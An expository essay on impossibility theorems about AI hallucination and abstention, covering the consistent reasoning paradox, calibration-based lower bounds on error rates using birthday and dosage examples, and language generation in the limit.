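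On harder questions, allowing a program to run forever is not enough. An oracle for the halting problem is an imaginary device that correctly answers every halting question. We can define new versions of A and B for programs that can consult this oracle. Imamura shows that no ordinary program, even one that may run forever, can be sound and cover both new sets. If one could, we could use the oracle to detect its endless runs and replace them with Abstain. The resulting program, which uses the oracle, would always halt and separate the new sets, but the earlier inseparability proof also applies to programs with the oracle and rules this out.

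### What share of the questions is lost

Imamura writes that the set of guaranteed correct answers "may have to be sharply restricted", but the theorem shows only that some answers must be missing, not how many. The share of undecidable questions that a sound system can answer ranges from nearly all to almost none. As Imamura acknowledges, the theorem is a worst-case result and does not estimate how often real systems hallucinate.

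In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) study Turing machines, which are idealized computers that read and write symbols on a tape. Their tape is infinite in only one direction, and the head starts at the closed end. If the head moves past that end, it falls off and the computation stops, but they do not count this as halting because the machine has not reached its halt state.

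Their method gives a sound system that runs a machine with n states for at most n steps. The system returns Yes if the machine reaches the halt state before repeating any other state, returns No if the head falls off the tape before the machine repeats a state, and otherwise abstains. As n grows, the share of machines on which it abstains approaches zero.

A random machine with many states usually enters a new state at each of its early steps, and its instruction for a new state is equally likely to move the head left or right. The head therefore moves like a random walk. A random walk that starts at the closed end of the tape eventually falls off with probability 1, so nearly all the machines fall off almost immediately. The halting problem remains undecidable, but the hard cases make up a share of these machines that approaches zero as the number of states grows.

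This result depends heavily on the type of machine. If the tape is infinite in both directions, the head cannot fall off, and the argument fails. For these machines, Hamkins and Miasnikov could guarantee definite answers for only about 13.5% (1/e²), those with no instruction that leads to the halt state. They describe the dependence on the type of machine as unsatisfactory. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited*, still listed the two-way case as open and pointed out that it is easy to imagine programming languages in which most programs halt, or run forever, for trivial reasons.

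Bienvenu and colleagues describe one kind of programming language in which the first part of a program is a routine and the rest is data for it. In such a language, any sound system F must abstain on at least a fixed share of halting questions. This is because one can write a routine that runs F on the question of whether the whole program, including the data, halts, and then does the opposite of any definite answer. F must abstain on this routine whatever data follows it. If the routine takes k bits to write, it begins one in every 2ᵏ programs of any given length from k bits up, so F abstains on at least that share of them. But with k = 1,000, the share is far too small for anyone to notice.

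A simple set can lead to a much larger loss. Astor and colleagues describe a simple set of density zero, which we can get from Post's construction by replacing 2i with i². Fewer than 1,000 of the first million numbers belong to this set, so a system that always returns No is right about more than 99.9% of those million numbers. Its error rate falls towards zero as the range grows, though it makes infinitely many errors. A sound system can return Yes only for members of the set and No for only finitely many numbers. Its coverage therefore has density zero, which means it leaves almost all the questions unanswered, even if it is allowed to run forever.

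## The consistent reasoning paradox and its "I don't know" function

Few people ask chatbots the undecidable questions that Imamura's theorem covers, such as what a given program will output. Bastounis and colleagues (2024) prove a similar limit for basic arithmetic, and their theorem includes abstention as the way for a system to avoid false answers.

They study consistent reasoning, which means answering every equivalent wording of a problem correctly. Ravikumar repeats their example, "Tell me the time!" and "What is the time?" They consider this ability central to human intelligence and argue that a system with it must sometimes abstain or be wrong. Hansen (2026), a co-author, connects the result to Alan Turing's remark that an infallible machine cannot be intelligent.

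The consistent reasoning paradox, or CRP, has five parts. They concern certain collections of problems in which each problem has many wordings.

- CRP I: If someone picks one wording of each problem, some program answers all the chosen wordings correctly.
- CRP II: A program that tries to answer every wording, and never abstains, gives infinitely many false answers to the same problems.
- CRP III: No program can always tell whether such a system's answer is correct. Even a checker that tosses coins cannot have a better than 50% chance of being right on every wording.
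- CRP IV: For some wordings, a system can return a correct answer but cannot give a correct logical explanation for it.
- CRP V: A program with a time budget can always return either "I know", with a correct answer and explanation, or "I don't know".

The paradox is that a program can get every problem right in one wording, but no program can get the same problems right in all their wordings.

### Two rates for one dose

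Bastounis and colleagues use a dosage problem as an example. A patient needs a total dose of 1 unit, and a device can deliver it at two rates, a₁ and a₂ units per second. If x₁ and x₂ are the seconds spent at each rate, the task is to minimise x₁ + x₂ subject to a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1, with neither time negative. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2, the answer is 2 seconds at the higher rate and none at the lower.

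The only difficulty is telling which rate is higher. This is trivial when both rates are written as fractions, but a wording can also give each rate as a program that prints its digits one by one. Infinitely many programs print the digits of 1/2, so the same problem has infinitely many wordings.

Suppose both programs have printed 0.5000 so far. Either rate might turn out to be higher because of a 1 in the 1,000th decimal place, and the answer would then be just under 2 seconds at that rate. Reading more digits will eventually reveal any difference, but the closer the rates are, the more digits it takes. If the rates are equal, no number of digits can confirm it, because the next digit might differ.

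When the rates are equal, every way of dividing the dose between them takes the same time, so the problem has infinitely many solutions. Such a problem is called multi-valued, while a problem with exactly one solution is single-valued. Spending one second at each rate as a compromise is correct only when the rates are equal.

### One wording or all of them

A small collection of dosage problems is enough to show how CRP I and CRP II work. It contains the tie, where both rates are 0.5, and every problem in which one rate is 0.5 and the other is 0.5 plus a single 1 in a later decimal place, such as 0.5001.

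If someone chooses one wording for each problem, only one of the chosen wordings describes the tie, and a program can store an answer to it. For the other chosen wordings, the program reads digits until it finds a difference. It is never wrong on the chosen wordings, as CRP I requires, but it would read digits forever on a new wording of the tie.

CRP II follows from the Consistent Guessing Problem in the previous section. Take any program M that may accept, reject or run forever, and turn it into a wording:

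1. The programs for both rates print 0.5. They then run M and print a 0 for each step it takes.
2. If M accepts, the program for rate 1 prints a 1 followed by zeros, and the program for rate 2 prints only zeros.
3. If M rejects, the program for rate 2 prints the 1 instead.

Rate 1 is higher if M accepts, and rate 2 is higher if M rejects. If M runs forever, the rates are equal and either choice is correct. A program that answered all these wordings correctly would therefore solve consistent guessing, which no program can do. As with undecidable sets, any program that always answers must be wrong infinitely often. This is a forced-answer result, because a program that may abstain doesn't have to guess.

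For any given system, we can also construct a wording on which it fails, much as in the halting example. The programs for both rates run a copy of the system on the wording itself and print zeros while they wait for its answer. If the system chooses one rate, they make the other one higher. If it abstains, they print zeros forever, so the rates are equal and either choice would have been correct. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove a related result for systems that may abstain: a system that makes no false claims fails to solve some tasks that people can provably solve.

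The failing wording contains the system's own program, and its length is at most the program's length plus a constant that depends on the programming language. A neural network with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so this construction would produce a question far longer than any chatbot accepts. Shorter failing wordings may exist, but the bound doesn't guarantee them.

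### Checking and explaining answers

CRP III builds on a question from *The extended Smale's 9th problem* (2021), which studies computation in areas such as optimisation and learning. Even if no algorithm solves a problem on every input, one may still succeed on many inputs, and users want to know which ones. An exit flag indicates whether a particular output is correct. The flag is easy to compute for an algorithm that is always far from a solution, since it can always report failure. For an algorithm that is sometimes right, computing the flag can be harder than solving the original problem.

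A system that always chooses rate 1 is wrong only when rate 2 is higher, and in the wordings built from M, that happens only when M rejects. A perfect checker for this system would have to determine, for every M, whether M ever rejects, which is as hard as the halting problem.

Choosing a correct rate is easier. A perfect guesser could do it for any wording by guessing the outcome of a program that compares the digits, accepts if rate 1 is higher and rejects if rate 2 is higher. The Alignment Forum essay in the previous section proved that even a perfect guesser is not always enough to solve the halting problem. Checking this very simple system is therefore strictly harder than replacing it with one that is always right.

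A checker that tosses coins cannot give the right verdict with a probability above 50% on every wording. Suppose one could. A program without coins could then run the checker on every possible sequence of tosses and, for each verdict, add up the probabilities of the runs that had finished with it. Eventually, one verdict's total would exceed 50%, and that verdict would have to be right. The program would thus be a perfect checker, which cannot exist. The best possible guarantee is therefore exactly 50%, which a checker can achieve by ignoring the wording and tossing one fair coin.

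Hansen describes the same step more dramatically, saying that an artificial superintelligence that is "pretty sure" of an answer, meaning more than 50% sure, can rewrite itself to become completely certain. This is correct if "sure" refers to the probability that its own coin tosses come out a certain way, but not if it refers to ordinary confidence, which depends on evidence. A model that is 80% sure of someone's birthday because its sources disagree cannot become certain by checking every possible outcome of its coin tosses.

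CRP IV also follows from the limit on always answering. Here, a logical explanation means a proof in some fixed formal theory that proves only true statements. If the theory could prove an answer correct for every wording of the dosage problem, a program could search through all the proofs until it found such an answer. That program would always answer and never be wrong, which CRP II rules out. So for some wordings, the theory cannot prove any answer correct. These wordings are all ties, because when the rates differ, the printed digits prove which answer is correct. A system that always chooses rate 1 is right on these wordings, but the theory cannot prove that it is.

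### Abstaining when the time runs out

CRP V allows the system to give up. Besides the wording, the system receives a number M, which is now a time budget and not a program. For the dosage problem, it could work like this:

1. Run the programs for both rates for M steps and collect the digits they print.
2. Use the digits to calculate the lowest and highest value that each rate could have.
3. If the lowest possible value of one rate is above the highest possible value of the other, and there are enough digits to calculate the time to the required accuracy, return "I know" and that time. The digits are the explanation.
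4. Otherwise, return "I don't know".

With rates of 0.5 and 0.5001, the output depends on how many decimal places the programs manage to print:

| Decimal places | Range for rate 1 | Range for rate 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.50 to 0.51 | I don't know |
| 4 | 0.5000 to 0.5001 | 0.5001 to 0.5002 | I don't know |
| 5 | 0.50000 to 0.50001 | 0.50010 to 0.50011 | I know: about 1.9996 seconds at rate 2 |

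Four places are not enough, because both rates could still be exactly 0.5001.

This system is sound for every M. If the problem is single-valued, the rates differ, and the system can detect the difference with a large enough budget. If the rates are equal, the problem is multi-valued, and every way of dividing the dose is correct. The system still abstains in this case, whatever the budget, because both ranges always contain the common rate.

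Other sound systems can answer some wordings of the tie. For example, if a wording gives the same program text for both rates, the rates must be equal and the system can safely choose either. But no program can recognise every tie. If a program could do that, it could answer all the ties and read digits for everything else, and CRP II would be false.

For the same reason, no program can calculate from every wording a budget large enough to reveal any difference that exists. If one could, the system could treat finding no difference within that budget as proof of a tie, and it would always answer correctly.

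With any fixed budget, the system must abstain on infinitely many wordings that have only one correct answer, but these may be rare in practice. For example, if the two rates being compared are random numbers between 0 and 1, knowing each to ten decimal places is not enough to tell which is higher for only about three pairs in ten billion.

### What the function computes

Bastounis and colleagues argue that a consistent system can be trustworthy, meaning that it never answers incorrectly, only if it implicitly computes an "I don't know" function. Hansen now calls this an indeterminacy function and says it determines when an AI is correct and when it cannot be fully confident.

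For a system with a time budget M, let k(w, M) be 1 if the system returns "I know" for wording w, and 0 if it returns "I don't know". Increasing M can change the value from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0. The "I don't know" function k(w) is 1 if k(w, M) is 1 for some M, and 0 otherwise. For the dosage system above, k(w) is 1 exactly when the rates differ.

A program can compute k(w, M), but it cannot always compute k(w). It can confirm that k(w) is 1 by trying larger and larger budgets until one works, but it has no general way to confirm that k(w) is 0, because the next budget might work. Functions that a program can approximate from one side like this belong to the class Σ₁, which Bastounis and colleagues use to describe the problems for which a trustworthy system is possible.

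With the "I don't know" function, the system recognises when it can answer and abstains by default. I think Ravikumar has this backwards in describing the function as a refusal triggered by inputs where consistent reasoning would force a made-up answer. If a program could recognise exactly the wordings that no budget will settle, it would recognise the ties, and the paradox would disappear.

The claim that every sound and consistent system must compute such a function is also weaker than it may seem. Any system that halts on every question and sometimes abstains already defines one, because anyone can run it and record 1 when it answers and 0 when it doesn't. Even a program that always abstains has such a function, which is always 0. CRP V is valuable because it also provides a system that answers every single-valued wording once the budget is large enough.

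### Exact numbers and every wording

The paradox depends on how the question supplies its numbers. If the rates are ordinary fractions or finite decimals, a program can compare them exactly and never has to abstain. If they are measurements, such as 0.50 give or take 0.01, the question does not contain their exact values, and no computation can recover them. The theorem's difficulty arises only when programs define the numbers exactly and the system has to work out which number each program prints.

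The dosage problem also requires the exact fastest schedule, not just a good one. If the rates are 0.5 and 0.500000001, choosing the lower rate takes about four billionths of a second longer. A program can always calculate the shortest possible time, which is 1 divided by the higher rate, to any accuracy without knowing which rate is higher. It can also find a schedule that comes as close to that time as required. A system that returned "either rate takes 2 seconds, to within five billionths of a second" would be sound and probably more useful than one that abstained. This doesn't refute the theorem, and other problems may not have such a convenient approximation, but it makes the medical example less worrying.

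I have more doubts about the demand that a system answer every equivalent wording. Two wordings count as equivalent if their programs print the same numbers, whether or not anyone can tell. No one can currently answer the following short wording. Rate 1 is 0.5 plus a 1 in the nth decimal place for every odd number n that equals the sum of its smaller divisors. Rate 2 is 0.5 plus a 1 in the nth decimal place for every even number n above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether either kind of number exists. If neither does, this wording is equivalent to the problem with two rates of 1/2, which is easy to solve. Recognising such an equivalence is very different from recognising that "Tell me the time!" and "What is the time?" mean the same thing, and people do not reason consistently in the sense that the theorem requires.

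A weaker demand would be to answer every wording that someone could prove equivalent. In the small collection of dosage problems, a program can meet this demand without ever abstaining or being wrong. It reads digits to look for a difference while searching for a proof that the wording describes the tie, and one of the two searches must succeed. Ravikumar describes the equivalent wordings as a family that a program can list, but if a program could list all the wordings of the tie, the same method would work and CRP II would not hold for this collection.

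*Two mathematical perspectives on AI hallucinations*, a review on the forum LessWrong, summarises the five parts sympathetically, but its author is unsure whether they apply beyond mathematical problems or problems that contain numerical constants. The examples support that caution, because the proofs need questions whose answers can depend on what a program does after any amount of time. A question about a birthday normally has no such dependence. A model that gets it wrong does so because it lacks the date, and the wording of the question contributes little to the error.

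Hansen goes much further, claiming that no modern chatbot has the necessary mechanism, that any AI without it will always hallucinate, and that superintelligence is impossible without it. Chatbots do give false answers, so none of them is sound. But the theorem doesn't show that the errors people see come from near-ties between numbers or anything similar.

It also doesn't show that the usual ways of making language models abstain would compute the function. Ravikumar, who uses the paradox to argue for benchmarks that reward abstention, notes that Bastounis and colleagues do not claim this for practical methods such as refusing below a confidence threshold. He also accepts that current language models do not strictly belong to the class of systems the theorem covers. A model that answers only when it is at least 95% confident can still be wrong on up to one answer in twenty, even if its confidence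 is accurate, whereas the system in CRP V is never wrong when it returns "I know".

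## The lower bound for calibrated models, which allows "I don't know"

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves a lower bound on how often a model gets facts such as birthdays wrong. Diagonal arguments and undecidable questions do not explain this error rate.

Their argument starts from a conflict between predicting text and writing it. People write sentences saying, for example, that a certain woman had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday, so a phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful. But a program that composes such sentences itself will almost always write something false, because it doesn't know who ate what. Pretraining optimizes a model for prediction, and people then use it for writing.

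### A bound without prompts or abstention

Kalai and Vempala make the setting as favourable to the model as they can. The training set contains n documents drawn independently from one fixed source. Each document contains at most one arbitrary piece of information, which is always true. The model writes new documents without a prompt. The training data do not help distinguish unseen truths from unseen falsehoods, so all unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true.

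With probability at least 99% over the choice of training set, their simplest bound is:

hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n

- MF is the share of facts in the training data that appear there exactly once.
- F is the number of true statements of the relevant kind, and H is the number of false ones.
- Miscalibration measures how far the model is from calibration to the training text. A model is calibrated if, for every probability z, the pieces of information that it generates with probability z have an average frequency of z in naturally occurring text.

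MF comes from an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. If 20% of the items in a large random sample occur only once, about 20% of new items from the same source will not be in the sample. A calibrated model has to write about unseen facts roughly as often as its source does, but it can't distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, and most unseen statements are false.

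The bound gives different rates for different kinds of facts. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once, a calibrated model should make up about half of the lunches it describes. References to published articles usually appear in several places, so the bound gives no reason to expect invented references. Models still invent them, and courts have fined lawyers for citing invented cases. Kalai and Vempala suggest that these errors may have other causes, such as limited model capacity. They also see no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic, because a model can learn the rules.

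This first version has no explicit "I don't know". The paper notes in a footnote that if a model's training data contain no such retractions, the model is unlikely to break off a sentence and admit that it has no idea. The paper also cautions against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, since further training can reduce it while making the model less calibrated.

### Turning a generator into a checker

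In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues add prompts and count "I don't know" as a valid response. In their proof, they compare writing a valid response with a task called Is-It-Valid, which only requires recognising one.

The first case has no prompts. Let V be the set of valid strings and E the set of plausible but wrong ones, and let |V| and |E| be their sizes. The training distribution p produces only valid strings. The model is another distribution, q, and its error rate, err, is the total probability q assigns to E.

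In the Is-It-Valid test, half of the strings come from p, and the other half are wrong strings chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a string x if q(x) is greater than 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of test strings that it misjudges, then:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here, δ is the absolute difference between the total probabilities that q and p assign to the accepted strings. It measures miscalibration at one threshold.

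The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgment separately.

1. Suppose the model accepts a wrong string. That string makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|. Accepted wrong strings therefore contribute at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
2. Suppose the model rejects some valid strings, which make up a share b of the training distribution and so b/2 of the test. The model must generate rejected strings with a total probability of at least b − δ. Each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones account for at most |V|/|E| of that total. The rest, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, falls on wrong strings.

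Adding the two parts gives the bound.

Theorem 1 extends this to prompts. A prompt c comes from some distribution μ, and each prompt has its own valid and wrong responses. If k is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt and m is the smallest number of wrong ones, the model accepts a response when its probability given the prompt exceeds 1/m, and the bound becomes:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − k/m − δ

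A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers (ignoring leap years) and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Allowing abstention raises k from 1 to 2, so k/m rises only from 1/364 to 2/364, less than 0.3 percentage points. Abstention has a much larger effect through δ, because a model can put far more probability on a valid response than it has in the training text.

When each prompt has exactly one valid response and abstaining is not an option, a related theorem has no δ. Kalai and colleagues illustrate it with a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", the model uses only "out of" in both cases. If it must choose between "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time on average over the two prompts, whether or not it is calibrated. If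 "I don't know" were also valid, it could give that response to both prompts and never be wrong.

Not every cause of a high Is-It-Valid error calls for abstention. A better model can fix some errors instead. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

Some other answers cannot be computed efficiently. Suppose the training text is a set of encrypted messages, each followed by its correct decryption, and the model lacks the key. If the encryption is secure, the model cannot distinguish a correct decryption from a random one, so its Is-It-Valid error is near one half. With a huge number of possible messages, the bound is close to 1 − δ. A calibrated model will therefore almost always output a wrong decryption, while a model that always abstains has δ near 1. The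 earlier theorems also describe computational limits, but this one gives an error rate.

### The singleton rate

Theorem 2 applies the same method to facts that follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues define them as follows:

- Each prompt c has a set of possible answers, and the correct one is drawn uniformly at random, independently of the answers to other prompts.
- The training text gives the correct answer to c with probability α_c and "I don't know" with probability 1 − α_c.
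- N is the number of training examples, each consisting of a prompt and a response.
- A prompt is a singleton if it appears with a definite answer exactly once in the training data. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N.

Whatever the learning algorithm, the following holds with probability at least 99%, where ln is the natural logarithm:

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

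The main step of the proof concerns people whose birthdays are missing from the training data. Those dates cannot affect the trained model, so we can treat them as drawn after training. Suppose that, for one such person, the model accepts 100 of the 365 dates. It has a 100/365 chance of accepting the right date, and the same chance of accepting a random wrong one. Right and wrong dates each make up half of the test, so the expected error for this person is one half. It would still be one half if the model accepted every date, or none. Doubling err_iiv therefore gives the share of questions about unseen birthdays, which the singleton rate estimates.

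Take N = 100 million and a singleton rate of 20%. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.5%. The third is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or about 1.5%. This leaves:

err ≥ 18% − δ

The theorem gives an informative bound only when the training set is large. With 100,000 examples, the third term alone would be about 33%, and the bound would be uninformative. The 2024 bound is uninformative for birthdays even with 100 million examples, because its term 300F/H would be 300/364, or 82%.

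Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound is nearly as high as it can be, by describing a calibrated learner that errs on at most about 20.1% of questions here. The learner memorizes every answer in the training data. For people whose answers are not there, it abstains at exactly the training text's rate and otherwise picks a date at random. The supplement to the published paper repeats this construction.

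### Four ways to handle an unseen birthday

Suppose that exactly 20% of questions are about people whose birthdays the model has not seen, and that it knows all the other birthdays. The table compares four models. In the last row, the training text contains "I don't know" instead of a date for the people in that 20%, and for similarly obscure people whom the text does mention.

| Response for unseen people | What the training text gives for them | δ | Wrong answers | Right answers |
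|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random date | Dates | 0% | 19.9% | 80.1% |
| "I don't know" | Dates | 20% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Always 1 January | Dates | 19.9% | 19.9% | 80.1% |
| "I don't know" | "I don't know" | 0% | 0% | 80.0% |

The model that picks random dates has δ = 0. Each guessed date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so only the memorized birthdays exceed the threshold. These make up 80% of both the model's output and the training distribution.

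The model in the second row answers "I don't know" for every unseen person. All of its output is above the threshold, but those responses make up only 80% of the training distribution, so δ is 20%. The lower bound falls to −2%, which permits an error rate of zero. Abstention escapes the theorem by making the model miscalibrated to the training text.

The bound shows that a model needs a large δ to avoid these errors, but a large δ isn't enough by itself. A model that gives 1 January for every unseen person is almost as miscalibrated as the one that abstains, yet it is wrong as often as the one that picks random dates.

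Abstaining gives up very few correct answers in this example. Out of 10,000 questions, 2,000 are about unseen people. Random guessing would get about 5 of these right and about 1,995 wrong, and a user could not tell which were right.

In the last row, the model can abstain and remain calibrated. The training text gives no definite answers about obscure people, so they produce no singletons, and the singleton rate falls to about zero. Real text is rarely like this, because obituaries give dates of birth and hardly anyone writes that they don't know a stranger's birthday.

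In the later version of their paper, published in *Nature* in April 2026, Kalai and colleagues deny that removing errors from the training data and adding abstentions would resolve most hallucinations. This is compatible with the last row of the table, because there the abstentions appear exactly where the model lacks an answer.

Adding abstentions at random can even increase errors. Suppose the training set has 100 million questions about 50 million people, all equally likely to come up, and every answer gives the date. Each person appears twice on average, and the singleton rate is about 13.5%. If a randomly chosen half of the answers are replaced with "I don't know", the singleton rate rises to about 18.4%, because many people who had two or more dated entries now have only one. A calibrated model then has fewer dates to learn from but must still give a date half the time for people it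 knows nothing about, so it errs more often.

The learner in the proof already knows α_c, the probability that the training text answers each question, even for questions it has never seen. Even if the abstentions in its training text are well placed, a real model would have to infer from them that it should also abstain on questions about other obscure people.

### Why pretraining favours the guess

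Pretraining minimises cross-entropy rather than δ itself. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln q(r) over the training responses r, where q(r) is the model's probability for r. A model that spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates gives the true date a probability of 1/365, so its loss is ln 365, or about 5.9. A model that puts 99% on "I don't know" and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the dates has a loss of ln 36,500, or about 10.5, when the text contains a date. If it put all its probability on "I don't know", its loss would be infinite. As long as the text gives dates, pretraining therefore favours the first model, although its output is much less reliable.

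Kalai and colleagues have a more general argument that δ should be small. They multiply the model's probabilities for all accepted responses by a number s, then rescale all the probabilities so they again add up to 1. At s = 1, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to s has magnitude δ. So if δ is not zero, a small change in s lowers the cross-entropy, and training has not reached a minimum. Any family of models flexible enough to make this adjustment should end up with a small δ. A small δ doesn't make a model accurate. The uniform distribution over all plausible strings has δ = 0 because none of its responses count as accepted, but nearly all its outputs are wrong.

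GPT-4 provides some supporting evidence. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often its choices were correct, and reinforcement learning made the match worse. However, as Kalai and Vempala note about the same result, calibration over the letters A to D differs from calibration over the statements a model generates. The evidence therefore doesn't directly show how large δ is. A developer could estimate δ by comparing the share of training samples that the model accepts with the share of its own outputs that it accepts.

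### Two meanings of calibration

The word "calibration" more often describes confidence. In this sense, a model is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. This compares the model's confidence with the truth, whereas δ compares the model's output with its training text.

The birthday model that abstains on unseen people can have perfectly calibrated confidence. It can assign 100% to the dates it has memorized, which are all correct, and 1/365 to any particular date for someone else. Its δ is still 20%, because the training text would have given dates for those people. A model can therefore have accurate confidence and depart from the training text by abstaining when that confidence is low.

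Mixing up the two meanings of calibration makes people who agree seem to contradict each other. The AI safety organisation FAR.AI summarises a talk by Vempala by describing penalties for "I don't know" in post-training as "destroying calibration", which sounds harmful. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models, which should not hallucinate, "should be poorly calibrated". These statements are compatible if the first is about calibration of confidence and the second is about calibration to the training text.

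Calibrated confidence doesn't prevent false answers either. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence has no calibration error, while one that always answers correctly with 0% confidence has the largest possible calibration error. The first model's confidence is accurate, but someone who ignores it still receives a false answer every time.

They therefore propose behavioural calibration, in which a prompt states a threshold t and the model should answer only if it is more than t confident, and otherwise abstain. For example, if t is 75% and the model is 80% confident in a date, it should give the date. If asked for a birthday that was not in its training data, it should abstain for any t above 1/365. At t = 0 it should guess, which most benchmarks also reward.

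Behavioural calibration is weaker than soundness, because the model may still answer when it has some chance of being wrong.

### Whether only base models must hallucinate

Kalai and colleagues claim that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They support this claim with the program that has a database and a calculator, which can, for example, give the chemical symbol for gold and the value of 3+8.

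The program is a counterexample to the claim that every language model must hallucinate. It is also consistent with the theorem, because its δ is large when the training text answers many questions that the program does not.

But Theorem 1 applies to any model at any stage of training, so "only for base models" describes it loosely. The bound depends on δ. If further training left δ near zero and added no facts, the singleton rate would still set a lower bound on the model's error rate. A base model that always abstained would not hallucinate, and neither would one that only repeated training examples when it had no prompt. Kalai and colleagues exclude such models because they fail at the purpose of pretraining, which is to approximate the distribution of text. More precisely, a model that has succeeded at pretraining must make errors on arbitrary facts it has not learned, as long as its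 training text keeps stating facts of that kind.

Giving up calibration may not help much if a model still makes new statements. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) consider any model, calibrated or not, in the 2024 setting without prompts. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements outside its training data. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and u the number of statements not in the training data. If the innovation rate is above zero, then with probability at least 1 − K/u the model hallucinates, meaning that it gives nonzero probability to a false statement.

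All unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and at most K of the u statements can be, so each one is true with probability at most K/u. If K/u is one in a million, even the unseen statement the model generates most often is almost certainly false. The bound on the rate then implies that, with probability at least 99%, false statements make up at least 99.99% of the model's innovation rate. In this setting, collecting more training data doesn't help a model that keeps generating unseen statements at the same rate.

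Das and Srivastava conclude that a model in this framework can avoid hallucination entirely only by never innovating. They treat "I don't know" like any other statement. They define a fact as any statement that the source of the training data can produce, so if "I don't know" appears in the training data, a model can repeat it forever without hallucinating. If it does not appear there, the theorem implies that it is almost certainly a hallucination. This second result depends on counting an abstention as false, and it has no bearing on false definite assertions.

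Das and Srivastava's experiment provides only weak support for a link between innovation and falsehood. They trained simple models, which predict each word from the one to six words before it, on 2,350 customer reviews. People and four language models then judged whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts that failed closely followed the share that were new. But models this simple often write nonsense, and the judges did not check whether any claim was true. Das and Srivastava say it remains unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

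Their theorem does support the objection that the database program, like a program that always abstains, shows only that a sound system is logically possible. Bowen Xu wanted machines to answer more than they have memorised, and for arbitrary facts, every such answer is a guess. Other theorems show a similar conflict between avoiding invalid output and producing the full range of valid output.

The best reply is that a calculator can correctly add two numbers that no one has added before. This doesn't contradict Das and Srivastava, because they assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is false for arithmetic. A system can therefore correctly answer questions it hasn't seen before if it has a reliable method, such as a calculation, a proof or a search of a trustworthy source. Each method lets it answer more questions, and it can still abstain when none of them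 works. When it abstains on arbitrary facts that it can't look up, it gives up only guesses, which can be worth very little, as the birthday example shows.

This reply makes a useful sound system plausible, but it doesn't show that one can be built from a language model. In the birthday example, each question has one wording and each person has a distinct name, so it is always clear whether the answer was in the training data. A real assistant has to determine which of several people with the same name a user means, and whether a question about the "start" of a war asks for the declaration or the first battle. It can match a question to the wrong entry and then give a false answer with complete confidence. The entries may also be wrong, since the theorem assumes error-free training data and text from the web contains errors.

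## Theorems that require breadth or disclosure

A system that answers only from reliable sources can avoid false statements but say too little to satisfy its users. Two impossibility results make usefulness a formal requirement. In one, the system must have breadth, meaning that it can produce every valid output. In the other, it must give the best answer its knowledge supports. A cautious system can meet every truth condition in these theorems and fail only the usefulness condition.

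### Generating from an unknown language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, ask what a program can learn from examples alone, without any assumptions about probability. A language here is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical English sentences. Strings in the language are valid and all others are invalid. A generator plays the following game against an adversary:

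1. The adversary secretly chooses a language K from a list L₁, L₂, L₃, … that the generator knows.
2. At each step, the adversary reveals a string from K. It controls the order, but it must eventually reveal every string in K.
3. After each example, the generator must output a string that it guesses is in K and that the adversary has not yet revealed. Nobody tells it whether the guess was right.

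The generator succeeds if, from some step onward, all its outputs are valid and not among the examples given so far. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this generation in the limit. The generator may make any finite number of errors first, and it doesn't have to detect when they have stopped.

Their main theorem is that one algorithm succeeds for every list. This is surprising because identifying K, which means eventually settling on its place in the list, is often impossible. Mark Gold proved this in 1967 for some simple families of languages, and Dana Angluin later worked out exactly which families allow identification.

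Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm generates from critical languages. A language is critical if it contains all the examples so far and is a subset of every earlier language on the list that also contains them. After t examples, the algorithm considers the first t languages, finds the last critical one and outputs a new string from it. Generating from the first language that contains all the examples would fail if a language before K on the list contained all of K and other strings as well, because no example from K would ever rule it out.

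The examples eventually rule out every language earlier in the list that does not contain all of K. From then on, K is critical, and any critical language later in the list is a subset of K. From some step onward, the algorithm therefore generates from K or a subset of it, so all its outputs are valid.

But the subset may keep shrinking, so the algorithm might end up generating from a very narrow part of K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to mode collapse, in which a model trained on varied data produces only a few kinds of output.

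### Integers with an unknown lower end

Numbers can take the place of strings. Suppose K is either all the integers or all the integers from −i upward, for some integer i ≥ 0. If the adversary has revealed 4, −2 and 7, then K might start at −2, −3 or −100, or have no lower end, but all of these candidates contain 8.

A generator that always outputs a number larger than any it has seen is therefore correct from the first step. *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* (2025) uses the same strategy for a collection of integer languages. The generator never has to identify K, but after seeing 7 it will never output −1 or 3, which are also valid.

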